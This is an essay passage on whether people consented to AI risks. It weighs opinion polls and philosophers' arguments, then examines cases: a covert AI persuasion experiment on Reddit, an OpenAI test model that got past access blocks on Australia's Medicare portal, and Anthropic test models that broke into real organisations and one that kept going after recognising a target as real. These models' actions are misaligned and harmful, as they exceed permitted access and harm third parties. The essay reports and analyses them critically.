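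People are much more aware of the risk to jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 how AI would affect the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Seventy-one per cent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in August 2024, and 14 per cent were not sure. The same person can be in Ana's position on losing her job to AI and in Ben's on AI that resists a shutdown, so a figure for the share of people unaware of "AI risk" is meaningful only if it specifies the risk.

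### Concern and objection

In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52 per cent of Americans said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Nine per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. Among adults under 30, 55 per cent were mainly concerned, the first time Pew had found a majority in that age group. Americans are more worried than people in most of the countries surveyed in 2025, where the median share who were mainly concerned was 34 per cent across 25 countries and the share in South Korea was 16 per cent.

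People can accept a risk that worries them, as a nervous patient does when she signs a consent form, or object to one that hardly worries them. The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023 and estimated that 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, while 70 per cent thought the government should regulate it much as the FDA regulates drugs. At least 42 per cent must therefore have held both views. The poll is old and people have probably become more worried since, but it shows why asking people how much they worry is a poor way to find out what they think companies should be allowed to do.

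The February 2026 survey came somewhat closer to that second question. Asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, 63 per cent said too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. But a resident who thinks the firm is rushing its test may still accept it next year with a better filter. To distinguish Ana from Ben, a survey would have to name a risk, then ask respondents whether they already knew of it and whether they agreed to bear it, which Pew's questions do not do.

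### Polls on building superintelligence

People disagreed about building very capable AI well before ChatGPT. Zhang (2019) found that Americans gave mixed support to developing "high-level machine intelligence", although they expected it to do more harm than good.

Bryson Gillette gave respondents a description of "superhuman AI" and asked how it should develop, if at all. Thirty per cent said nobody should ever build it. About another third would allow it only after it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette combined these two groups into the 64 per cent who are not "bought in". Another 16 per cent were "bought in", meaning they would leave development to normal business processes or have it happen as quickly as possible, and 16 per cent were ambiguous. For AI that merely matches human experts, 56 per cent were not bought in. The report puts support for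 this less powerful AI at just under one in ten in its summary, but at 17 per cent later on.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, published the poll. It also organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg covered on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The statement, quoted in full in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and five Nobel laureates.

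Under the second condition, the signatories would want the ban to stand until the public supported lifting it, even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe. So they treat the public's lack of a say as a reason for the ban, separate from the danger. The Statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how large a majority counts as strong, or how much people should know before they answer.

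According to the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit organisation, more than 50,000 people have signed. Like Ana, each of them has put an objection on record, whereas people in a poll only answer when asked. But the number of signatures is at most a lower limit on the number of objectors, since most people who object to something never sign a letter about it.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure apparently counts everyone except the 5 per cent of respondents who wanted development as quickly as possible. It therefore includes people who would leave development to normal business, were ambiguous or had no opinion. The 30 per cent who would never allow superhuman AI clearly object to it. Those who want proof of safety first also object to building it now, but would accept it once that condition was met. Answers also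 depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 66 per cent rated possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which only 37 per cent were concerned that AI could end the human race. These results are compatible, because someone can think extinction is a good reason not to build something and still doubt that it will happen.

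### Telling people first and then asking

Surveys usually ask people what they already think. To learn what Ben would say, someone has to tell him about the test and then ask him. The FLI poll did this to some extent, because respondents read a description of what superhuman AI could do. They also read that companies intended to build it, that supporters expected "enormous benefits" while critics warned of "extreme risks", and that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. But every respondent read the description, so we can't tell from the results how much it changed anyone's mind. To measure that, the pollsters would have needed a second group, chosen at random, who answered without reading it. A campaigning organisation may also describe a risk differently from a company that wants to sell the product.

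In the poll, people who knew more about AI seemed more opposed to it. The firm put 24 per cent of respondents in its high-knowledge group and 15 per cent in its low-knowledge group. Possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI according to 79 per cent of the high-knowledge group and 48 per cent of the low-knowledge group. This suggests that many unaware people would object if they learned more. But the firm treated "AI can already deceive people and resist a shutdown" as a correct answer, so a worried person who guessed would have scored better than an optimistic one. The pattern also reverses when people rate their own knowledge. Forty-six per cent of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 52 per cent of those who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, compared with 39 per cent of the low scorers. Some of these supporters presumably know a great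 deal about AI, though many also earn their living from it.

The Harvard study of an event on existential risk is better evidence in one respect, because it compared the same people before and after the event. But it measured their estimates of the risk rather than their willingness to bear it.

In Pew's annual surveys, concern about AI doesn't seem to simply follow awareness. Between the summers of 2023 and 2025, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33 to 47 per cent, while the share who were mainly concerned went from 52 to 50 per cent. Some people may have become more worried and others less, and much of what they heard was probably about what AI can do for them. Still, we can't assume that unaware people would all object if they were better informed.

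### The taxi driver who asks

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi ride. The passenger is travelling with his two closest family members when a bridge starts to lift in front of them. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger declines.

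Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to decide whether to release its GPT-5 model. He sees three main differences. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. The possible loss is everyone on Earth rather than four people, although he grants that the benefits of GPT-5 are also much greater than five minutes saved. The driver asks the people whose lives he is risking, whereas Altman has asked few or none of those he may be putting at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty than the driver to hold back.

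The driver's question matters only if he would accept a refusal. If he asks, hears "no" and jumps anyway, he treats his passengers as the firm treated Ana. If they are asleep and he jumps without waking them, they are in Ben's position. Häggström's example, in which the driver asks and presumably listens, supports a duty to ask but doesn't show which of these other two drivers is worse.

Häggström asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent" rather than consent from each person. Individual vetoes would stop nearly every large project, as Hansson argued, and anything weaker would leave people unable to opt out. Häggström thinks the closest comparison in the literature may be geoengineering, which would also affect virtually everyone on the planet. Collective consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he thinks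 we currently have neither. This consent would be necessary even if no catastrophe followed, because success would also transform work and much of the rest of society.

This proposal fits risks that nobody can individually escape, but it raises the question of who votes. AI companies operate under the laws of a few countries, and American voters can't consent on behalf of Kenyans, half of whom had heard nothing about AI in 2025. Voters also leave decisions to their governments, which might be reasonable when they trust their government to regulate AI effectively, but many don't. In the 25-country surveys, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to do so, compared with 44 per cent of Americans and 22 per cent of Greeks.

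A vote also changes people's positions, but it can leave some of them still objecting. Suppose that everyone learns about the risk and 60 per cent vote to accept it. Nobody is now in Ben's position, but 40 per cent are in Ana's, because they know about the risk and refused it. They have at least had a say, and if the procedure was fair they may have a duty to accept the result, as people accept taxes that they voted against. Political philosophers dispute how far this holds for a chance of death, especially one that falls on everybody, and no survey can settle that dispute.

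### Whether the public has already refused

The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, argues that the companies never asked anybody whether they wanted AI chatbots, and that the public has made its dislike of AI plain. Torres recalls that Altman spoke in 2016 of letting large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, and says that OpenAI never did so. Torres also compares AI executives who speak openly of a chance of human extinction to the head of a fertiliser company announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America, a case in which the authorities would surely step in.

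Torres cites as evidence a survey by the jobs site Glassdoor, in which 81 per cent of American employees had a favourable view of AI in 2019 and 43 per cent do today. Torres also cites "a 2026 Pew study" in which half of adults were mainly concerned about AI and 10 per cent mainly excited. These figures match Pew's survey of June 2025. Its June 2026 figures, 52 and 9 per cent, support Torres's case slightly more.

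Torres concludes that in a vote "the public would likely terminate the entire endeavor", but the polls don't support so strong a conclusion. Only 17 per cent of respondents to the FLI poll would never allow expert-level AI, and about half of American adults use chatbots. But 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. If those answers reflect how people would vote, Americans would probably vote to stop the race to build advanced AI but keep chatbots.

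It is also unclear whether answering a pollster counts as refusing. Ana wrote to the firm, which read her letter, but a woman who tells Pew that AI is advancing too quickly has not addressed OpenAI, and the published result doesn't name her. Her answer, like Ben's standing objection, is good evidence of what she wants. But if a refusal places a special demand on whoever receives it, it is less clear that a percentage in a report does so. Torres's complaint that nobody asked applies to people who never heard of the risk, while the complaint that nobody listened applies to those who heard of it and objected.

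### Whether anyone can be informed enough

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the more radical position that research on artificial general intelligence is unethical in the way that some experiments on human beings are (*Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, 2013). By such research he means work on machines that could solve any kind of problem and improve themselves. He proposes review boards like those in medicine, which would identify this research so that others could restrict or ban it. Another argument associated with him is that if nobody can predict or explain what a superintelligence would do, nobody can know what they would be agreeing to, so no consent to building one could be valid.

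Even if this is right, it doesn't put everyone in Ben's position. Ben has not heard of the test, whereas someone who has read about superintelligence knows that companies are trying to build it, that it might kill her and that nobody can reliably estimate the chance. If she objects, she is in Ana's position. She lacks details that nobody has, but she knows enough to refuse, because a valid refusal requires much less information than a valid acceptance.

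The argument may also rule out valid consent. If patients can validly consent to an early drug trial before anyone knows all the side effects, someone might likewise consent to a risk of unknown size, provided she knows its size is unknown. Defenders can answer that a drug trial has a limited worst case, which the doctor can state, and that each patient risks only her own life. These differences are considerable, but they concern how bad the worst outcome is and who bears it, not whether people understand their situation.

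If nobody could ever be informed enough to consent, Häggström's informed electorate would be impossible, and public support could never meaningfully satisfy the second condition of the Statement on Superintelligence. Voters could still validly say no. That would suit people who favour a permanent ban, but it would make the call for public consent rather pointless, since only a "no" could count.

### Use as consent, and the chance of an informed yes

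Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 51 per cent did not. Some people argue that the public has already consented to AI's risks by using it, but those who didn't use chatbots did not consent in that way, and they face the same risk of an AI catastrophe as users do. People also don't always use AI deliberately. Search engines put AI summaries above their results, and 10 per cent of adults weren't sure whether they ever read them. Among employed adults, 38 per cent used chatbots for work, and some of them may feel that they have to.

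Even willing users have consented only to particular things. A man who asks a chatbot for a recipe accepts that the recipe may be bad, but he does not agree that the company may build a superintelligence. Similarly, a resident who agrees to some noise has not agreed to a chance of death. The FLI poll supports this, because only 27 per cent of the people who did not support superhuman AI had never used AI tools. Most of the others presumably used AI and still opposed building it. Younger Americans use chatbots more than older ones, but 48 per cent of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

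Using an AI product is a poor sign that a subscriber accepts the risk of AI development, because if she cancels, the development continues and her own risk hardly changes. A defender of the companies could still say that users pay for the development, and that a subscriber who knows this shares some responsibility for the result. That seems right, and it may weaken her complaint.

A better reply is that an informed public might say yes. People see large benefits in AI as well as dangers. In the FLI poll, 83 per cent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 67 per cent thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. An informed person can also accept quite a high risk. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might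 save humanity from other dangers.

If most people took Aaronson's view after hearing the facts, many unaware people would be like a Ben who would have accepted the test, and their complaint would be weaker. But they haven't actually agreed, and what people accept may depend on how someone presents the risk. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He doesn't treat this figure as decisive, but voters may well answer differently if they hear "8,000 deaths" instead of "one in a million". Häggström also warns against applying a 2 per cent limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent chance of extinction, the chance that at least one of 35 releases would cause it is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 per cent, and people who accepted the first release would not have agreed to that.

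### An illustration with invented numbers

The total weight of objection to a risk can be written as *O* + *kqU*, which combines these facts with the moral question about Ana and Ben. Here *O* is the share of people who know of the risk and object to it, *U* is the share who are unaware of it, and *q* is the share of unaware people who would object if they knew. The weight of a would-be objection relative to a stated one is *k*. People who think overriding Ana is worse than exposing Ben will choose a *k* below 1, and those who think the reverse will choose one above 1.

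Suppose that *O* is 0.3, *U* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6. The remaining 20 per cent of people know of the risk and have not objected. The unaware people who would object make up 30 per cent of the population (0.6 × 0.5), the same share as those who have already objected. The table gives the total now and the total if everyone learns of the risk and the developers go ahead anyway, so that *U* falls to 0 and *O* rises to 0.6.

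| *k* | Total while half are unaware | Total once everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Telling people raises the total from 0.45 to 0.60 when *k* is 0.5, which is the puzzle about disclosure again, but lowers it when *k* is 1.5. Even with *k* at 0.5, unaware people contribute a third of the total (0.15 of 0.45), so a developer who counted only stated objections would leave out that third.

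The value of *q* matters as much as that of *k* because the formula depends only on their product. If *k* is 1, raising *q* from 0.6 to 0.9 brings the total to 0.75, and lowering *q* to 0.2 brings it to 0.40. Keeping *q* at 0.6 and raising *k* to 1.5 also gives 0.75. A good study of what people say after learning about a risk could therefore change the total as much as a philosophical argument about *k*.

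The existing polls don't provide these values. When pollsters inform people of a risk before asking their opinion, they measure *O* + *qU*, the total when *k* is 1, because they don't separate people who already objected from those who object only after being informed. For superhuman AI, this sum would be 0.30 in the FLI poll if we count only people who would never allow it, and 0.64 if we include those who want proof of safety first. To work out the total for any other *k*, the pollsters would also have to ask who knew of the risk before reading the description.

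The formula also leaves out much that matters morally. It gives no weight to unaware people who would have accepted the risk, though they too had no say, or to people who know of the risk but keep silent because they think objecting is useless. It treats a company that hid a risk the same as one that failed to notice it. It uses a single *k* for everyone. Kagan's objection to adding up separate factors applies here, because a would-be objection may deserve more weight when a warning would have let the person protect herself. Finally, the formula counts people without measuring how much danger each of them faces, so a total of 0.45 could describe objections to a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a lost afternoon or to a 1 in 50 chance of extinction.

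## AI cases in which people did not know or had refused

A poll can estimate how many people are unaware of a risk, but not why they are unaware or what they would have done if told. Documented incidents are better evidence on both points, but they are less clear-cut than the story of Ana and Ben, because the same person may be unaware of one thing and have refused another.

### AI-written comments on a debate forum

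On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments there, as Willison recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* gives the total as more than 1,700 comments, in a forum with over 3.8 million members. The researchers didn't tell readers that an AI had written the comments.

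In some of the comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor, someone who worked with trauma patients, or a Black person who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers also used a second AI to infer users' age, race, gender, location and political beliefs from their posting histories, to make the replies more persuasive.

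This risk was mild compared with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. A user might have changed their mind because of an invented assault or confided in an invented survivor. The researchers read each comment before posting it, which should have kept out the worst ones. But the comments may have had considerable influence, since Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers' draft paper found them three to six times more persuasive than human ones, as measured by deltas.

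The users did not know about the experiment. Ho (2025) reports that the moderators learned of it from the researchers, who described their message as a disclosure step in the study. The moderators told the users on 26 April 2025, after the experiment had ended. Reddit, the company, had not known about it either.

The researchers knew that the forum had a rule against AI-generated comments. In their message to the moderators, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking it but said the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The rule is similar to Ben's standing objection, though it isn't quite a refusal by each user, since the moderators enforced it and some members may not have cared about it. But people who relied on the rule had some reason to assume they were arguing with a person.

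The researchers would also have had trouble claiming that the forum would have agreed. According to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the moderators said they had helped more than a dozen research teams before, and they considered it acceptable for OpenAI to have run an experiment on an offline archive of the forum. They might well have agreed to a different study, but like the colleague who would lend his book if asked, they could still resent researchers who didn't ask.

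Asking every user would have spoiled the measurement, because people who know they may be arguing with an AI are likely to read its comments differently. The study therefore depended on the users' ignorance, which is wrong on Korsgaard's reading of Kant. The researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed to see AI comments at some point in the following months without being told which ones they were. That would have been slower and less realistic, but would have let people consent to the deception in advance.

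Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. Ethics review is supposed to protect people who can't object to research because they don't know about it. The committee gave the right advice here, but the researchers went ahead without following it.

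The moderators wrote in their post, "We think this was wrong", and many of the users who replied were angry too, though they were not a random sample. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company issued formal legal demands. The researchers later decided not to publish, and the university said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. These responses do not help a user who changed her mind because of an invented story and never went back to the thread.

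### The Medicare breach, from June to September

The statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, publishes totals for things like medicine subsidies. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased model on research questions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figure, gained access to parts of the portal that are closed to the public, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI said it hadn't authorised this and had found no evidence that the material included anyone's medical records.

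The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June (the morning of 19 June in Australia). KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, but OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), also gives June. Three periods can be separated using documents that the government released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day.

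| Period in 2026 | Length | OpenAI | The government | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 days | Unaware | Unaware | Unaware |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | Knew | Unaware | Unaware |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 days | Knew | Had OpenAI's email | Unaware |

OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August, so the company may have known slightly earlier than the table suggests.

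For the first 55 days, OpenAI didn't know about the breach, like a firm that hasn't noticed its machine leaking. It didn't conceal anything, but it had let an experimental model use the live internet without the full safeguards of its public products. It found the breach only because its models' attack on another company, Hugging Face, in July led it to review earlier tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. If it could have had such monitoring in June, its ignorance was at least partly careless.

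Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, made the same point with an image similar to Steigleder's pistol on the table. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach while Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

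A few days of checking would have been reasonable, since a false alarm wastes an agency's time. But the portal remained vulnerable while OpenAI checked. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after OpenAI emailed. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had reacted as quickly, the portal would have gone offline on 17 August, 29 days sooner. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone else got in during those weeks, so the delay may have created a risk without causing harm, but the agency still lost 29 days in which it could have protected itself.

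The wait didn't guarantee accuracy either. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. IT-Online reports that OpenAI later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

How OpenAI sent the news also mattered. It emailed an address for public tip-offs, and staff saw the message about a day and a half later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that a minister admitted staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes. OpenAI's message therefore risked being dismissed, like the firm's letter to a resident who thinks it is a joke. A company that has broken into a government system can reasonably be expected to telephone someone.

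For the last 14 days, the government had the email but had not told the public. Officials spent part of that time confirming the weakness and closing the portal. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The portal was offline by the evening of 15 September, so officials no longer needed to stay silent to keep other intruders out. They could still say that they didn't understand what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. That resembles OpenAI's excuse, although the officials told the public two days after the briefing.

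Patients lost very little by not knowing. The portal held totals rather than individual records, and a patient who heard about the breach in August could hardly have done anything with the information. Whoever was responsible for the portal at Services Australia has the strongest complaint about the delay. Citizens can also complain that they couldn't hold their government to account for a weakness they hadn't heard of. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also cover why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

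In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that blocks on the portal were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. By blocking access, Services Australia had in a sense objected to any intruder before it knew of one. But nobody at OpenAI had seen the agent meet these blocks, so the company did not override the agency in the way that the firm overrode Ana after reading her letter. It would be more accurate to blame OpenAI for running a model that might ignore a refusal when no employee was watching.

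### What Australia did about it

On 10 November, the Australian government announced that it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. AI companies will have to report such incidents immediately, and a new regulator will be able to penalise those that don't, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. Officials will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm, even if the company didn't know what the model was doing.

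OpenAI seems unlikely to face a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This is a real case of the puzzle about telling people, because disclosure brought the company a public rebuke and an inquiry, while silence might have had no consequences. The review proposes requiring disclosure and, according to HeadTopics, giving companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. This protection is awkward because it treats wrongdoers more leniently, but the agency can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about, and it needs the information more than it needs to punish the company.

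### Organisations that a test reached by mistake

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to check its own records too. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company says it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in total. The models were supposed to break into invented companies on a sealed network, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet.

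In the most serious incident, a model gained access to several hundred rows of one organisation's data. If any of those rows were about customers, the customers depended on the organisation to tell them. In another incident, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company the model had not targeted. Nobody could have asked that company for consent in advance, because nobody knew the test would affect it.

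The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and wrote to the organisations on 27 July. An organisation that a model broke into in April therefore went 88 to 117 days without hearing from Anthropic, depending on the date of the break-in, but Anthropic knew for only about three of those days. OpenAI had known for at least 29 days when it emailed Services Australia. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

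Anthropic didn't hide the intrusions, but it was partly to blame for not knowing about them. It acknowledges that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have checked the internet connections beforehand, watched the tests as they ran and read the records more thoroughly. Some of those records could have alerted the company, because in all four runs against one organisation, the model's written reasoning identified the system as real, and the model continued anyway.

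In another of the incidents, the model stopped when evidence emerged that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged because this was its newest model, but notes that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. But by then the model had already broken into the target organisation, which had no say in whether the model would go further.

Telling the organisations was useful straight away. Anthropic says it is working with the two it reached to repair the damage, and they can now look for weaknesses that other intruders might use. They are in a better position than a resident who hears about the firm's test after it has finished, because a stolen password remains dangerous until somebody changes it.

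### Driverless cars in San Francisco

State agencies, not cities, license driverless cars in California. In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, asked the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport agencies formally protested. The fire department had logged more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work, and its chief described them to the commission. On 10 August, after hours of public comment, the commission approved the expansion by three votes to one. One of the commissioners in favour had worked for Cruise as a lawyer.

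Residents who objected to the cars knew about them, so they seem to be in Ana's position. They could avoid the cars only by keeping off the streets, and some protesters resorted to disabling the cars. But unlike Ana, they had a hearing before a public body, and it wasn't the companies that overruled them. Other residents wanted the cars, including some disabled people who hoped for easier travel, so the veto problem arose here too.

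The dissenting commissioner, Genevieve Shiroma, thought the commission didn't yet have enough information about emergencies. People who objected because of emergencies were therefore giving the commission evidence about the risk as well as refusing to bear it, as Ana would if she told the builders of a flood barrier that her house is on a hill.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's early reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 in an agreement with federal prosecutors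 over its reporting. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

Cruise is unusual because both kinds of complaint apply to it within two months. In August it expanded despite well-known objections, and in October it didn't give regulators a fact they needed. Regulators punished it for the omission, not the expansion. That doesn't prove the omission was worse, because the state had authorised the expansion and a woman had been seriously injured by the time of the omission. But it fits the idea that a licensing system depends on accurate information even more than on agreement. A regulator can overrule a city and still protect it, but only if the regulator knows what the cars are doing.

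Waymo kept its permits and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) estimated that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figure covers several cities and comes from Waymo's own researchers, but if it is even roughly right, the cars make walking safer for most residents, including those who objected. On Hansson's account, that gives the state a good reason to override an objection to the cars being on the road.

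Counts of pedestrian injuries do less to address the fire department's concerns, since they don't include delays to ambulances. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights and held up traffic. The city's position has also become more mixed. In April 2025 the mayor, Daniel Lurie, announced that Waymo would be able to use Market Street, which is closed to most private cars. Later that year, one member of the Board of Supervisors proposed asking the state to let county voters decide on driverless cars.

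Evidence from 2025 can't show that the commission was entitled to overrule the city in 2023. If a firm ignores Ana's letter and later finds that its test improved her health, it was lucky. The commission had a better case than that firm, because it had some safety data and could suspend the permits if things went wrong. But it would have treated the objectors better by first requiring the companies to solve the problem with fire crews.

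### Turbines beside a neighbourhood in Memphis

In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre for training AI in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and people in Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood nearby, already lived with a lot of industrial pollution. The first turbines ran without an air permit, on the view that temporary turbines didn't need one during their first year. As a result, there was no public hearing for neighbours before the turbines started.

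In early 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, published aerial photographs showing 35 on the site. Residents spoke against the permit at a crowded public hearing in April, and the Shelby County Health Department granted it in July, with limits on emissions. City tests in June had found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but critics complained that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

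Here the same people moved from Ben's position to Ana's. In 2024 many of them breathed the exhaust without knowing about the turbines or having any chance to object, and in 2025 they objected and lost. Knowing did help them, because they could organise, hire lawyers and demand measurements. That pressure may have influenced the emission limits, although the law would have required some limits anyway. Few could simply move house, so the permit process was their main way to protect themselves.

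It is hard to say whether the residents' complaint became stronger or weaker in 2025. They now had an official decision against them, which is painful for people who believe officials have ignored their neighbourhood for decades. But the decision came with public documents, enforceable limits and a right to appeal, none of which they had while the turbines ran without a permit. All of this changed as the residents went from not knowing to objecting, so we can't isolate the effect of their refusal.

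### Comparing the cases

| Case | Why people were unaware, or how they objected | What they could do once they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment | Researchers concealed it | Leave the discussion or distrust the comments | A warning, and no publication |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI failed to notice, then delayed | Close the portal | An apology and plans for new laws |
| Anthropic's tests | Nobody noticed a misconfiguration | Repair their systems | Notice within days and help with repairs |
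| San Francisco | City and residents objected at hearings | Very little individually | One company lost its permits after a crash |
| Memphis | No hearing at first, then objections | Contest the permit | A permit with emission limits |

These cases best support the self-protection argument. Services Australia closed its portal within five days of OpenAI's email, after 84 days of inaction because it did not know about the problem. San Francisco residents knew about the cars but were still exposed to them whenever they crossed the road. If disclosure is valuable mainly because people can act on it, companies owe it most urgently to whoever can act, which in the Medicare case was a security team rather than 27 million Australians.

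It also matters why people did not know. The Zurich researchers could have told users at any time and chose not to, whereas Anthropic told the organisations within days of finding out. Both had exposed people who had no say, and Anthropic's models did more tangible damage, but the researchers' conduct looks worse in one respect, because they planned for users not to know. OpenAI moved from one position towards the other in August, when it learned something that Services Australia needed to know, even though it did nothing new to the portal.

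The argument from authority is much harder to test, because no two of these cases match as Ana's and Ben's do. In San Francisco, a public commission held a hearing and then overruled objectors who faced traffic risks. In Australia, a private company accidentally exposed an agency to a data breach. If most people found one case worse, they could be responding to any of these differences.

The anger that followed each case can't settle the question either. Albanese called a breach with minor effects "completely unacceptable", and it became a national scandal partly because it involved a foreign company and a much-loved public service. The organisations in Anthropic's tests may have lost more, but Anthropic didn't name them and no prime minister spoke on their behalf.

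The cases available for study are also biased toward objections, because an objection usually leaves a record, such as a protest filed with a commission or a transcript of a hearing. A risk that nobody notices leaves a record only if the company or researcher responsible finds and reports it. All three cases of unawareness became public because the people who had imposed the risk eventually reported it, and the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing on their own. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and most of those incidents will never appear in a list like this one. Cases that a company discovers but doesn't disclose won't appear at all, and people in Ben's position probably have the strongest complaint in those cases.
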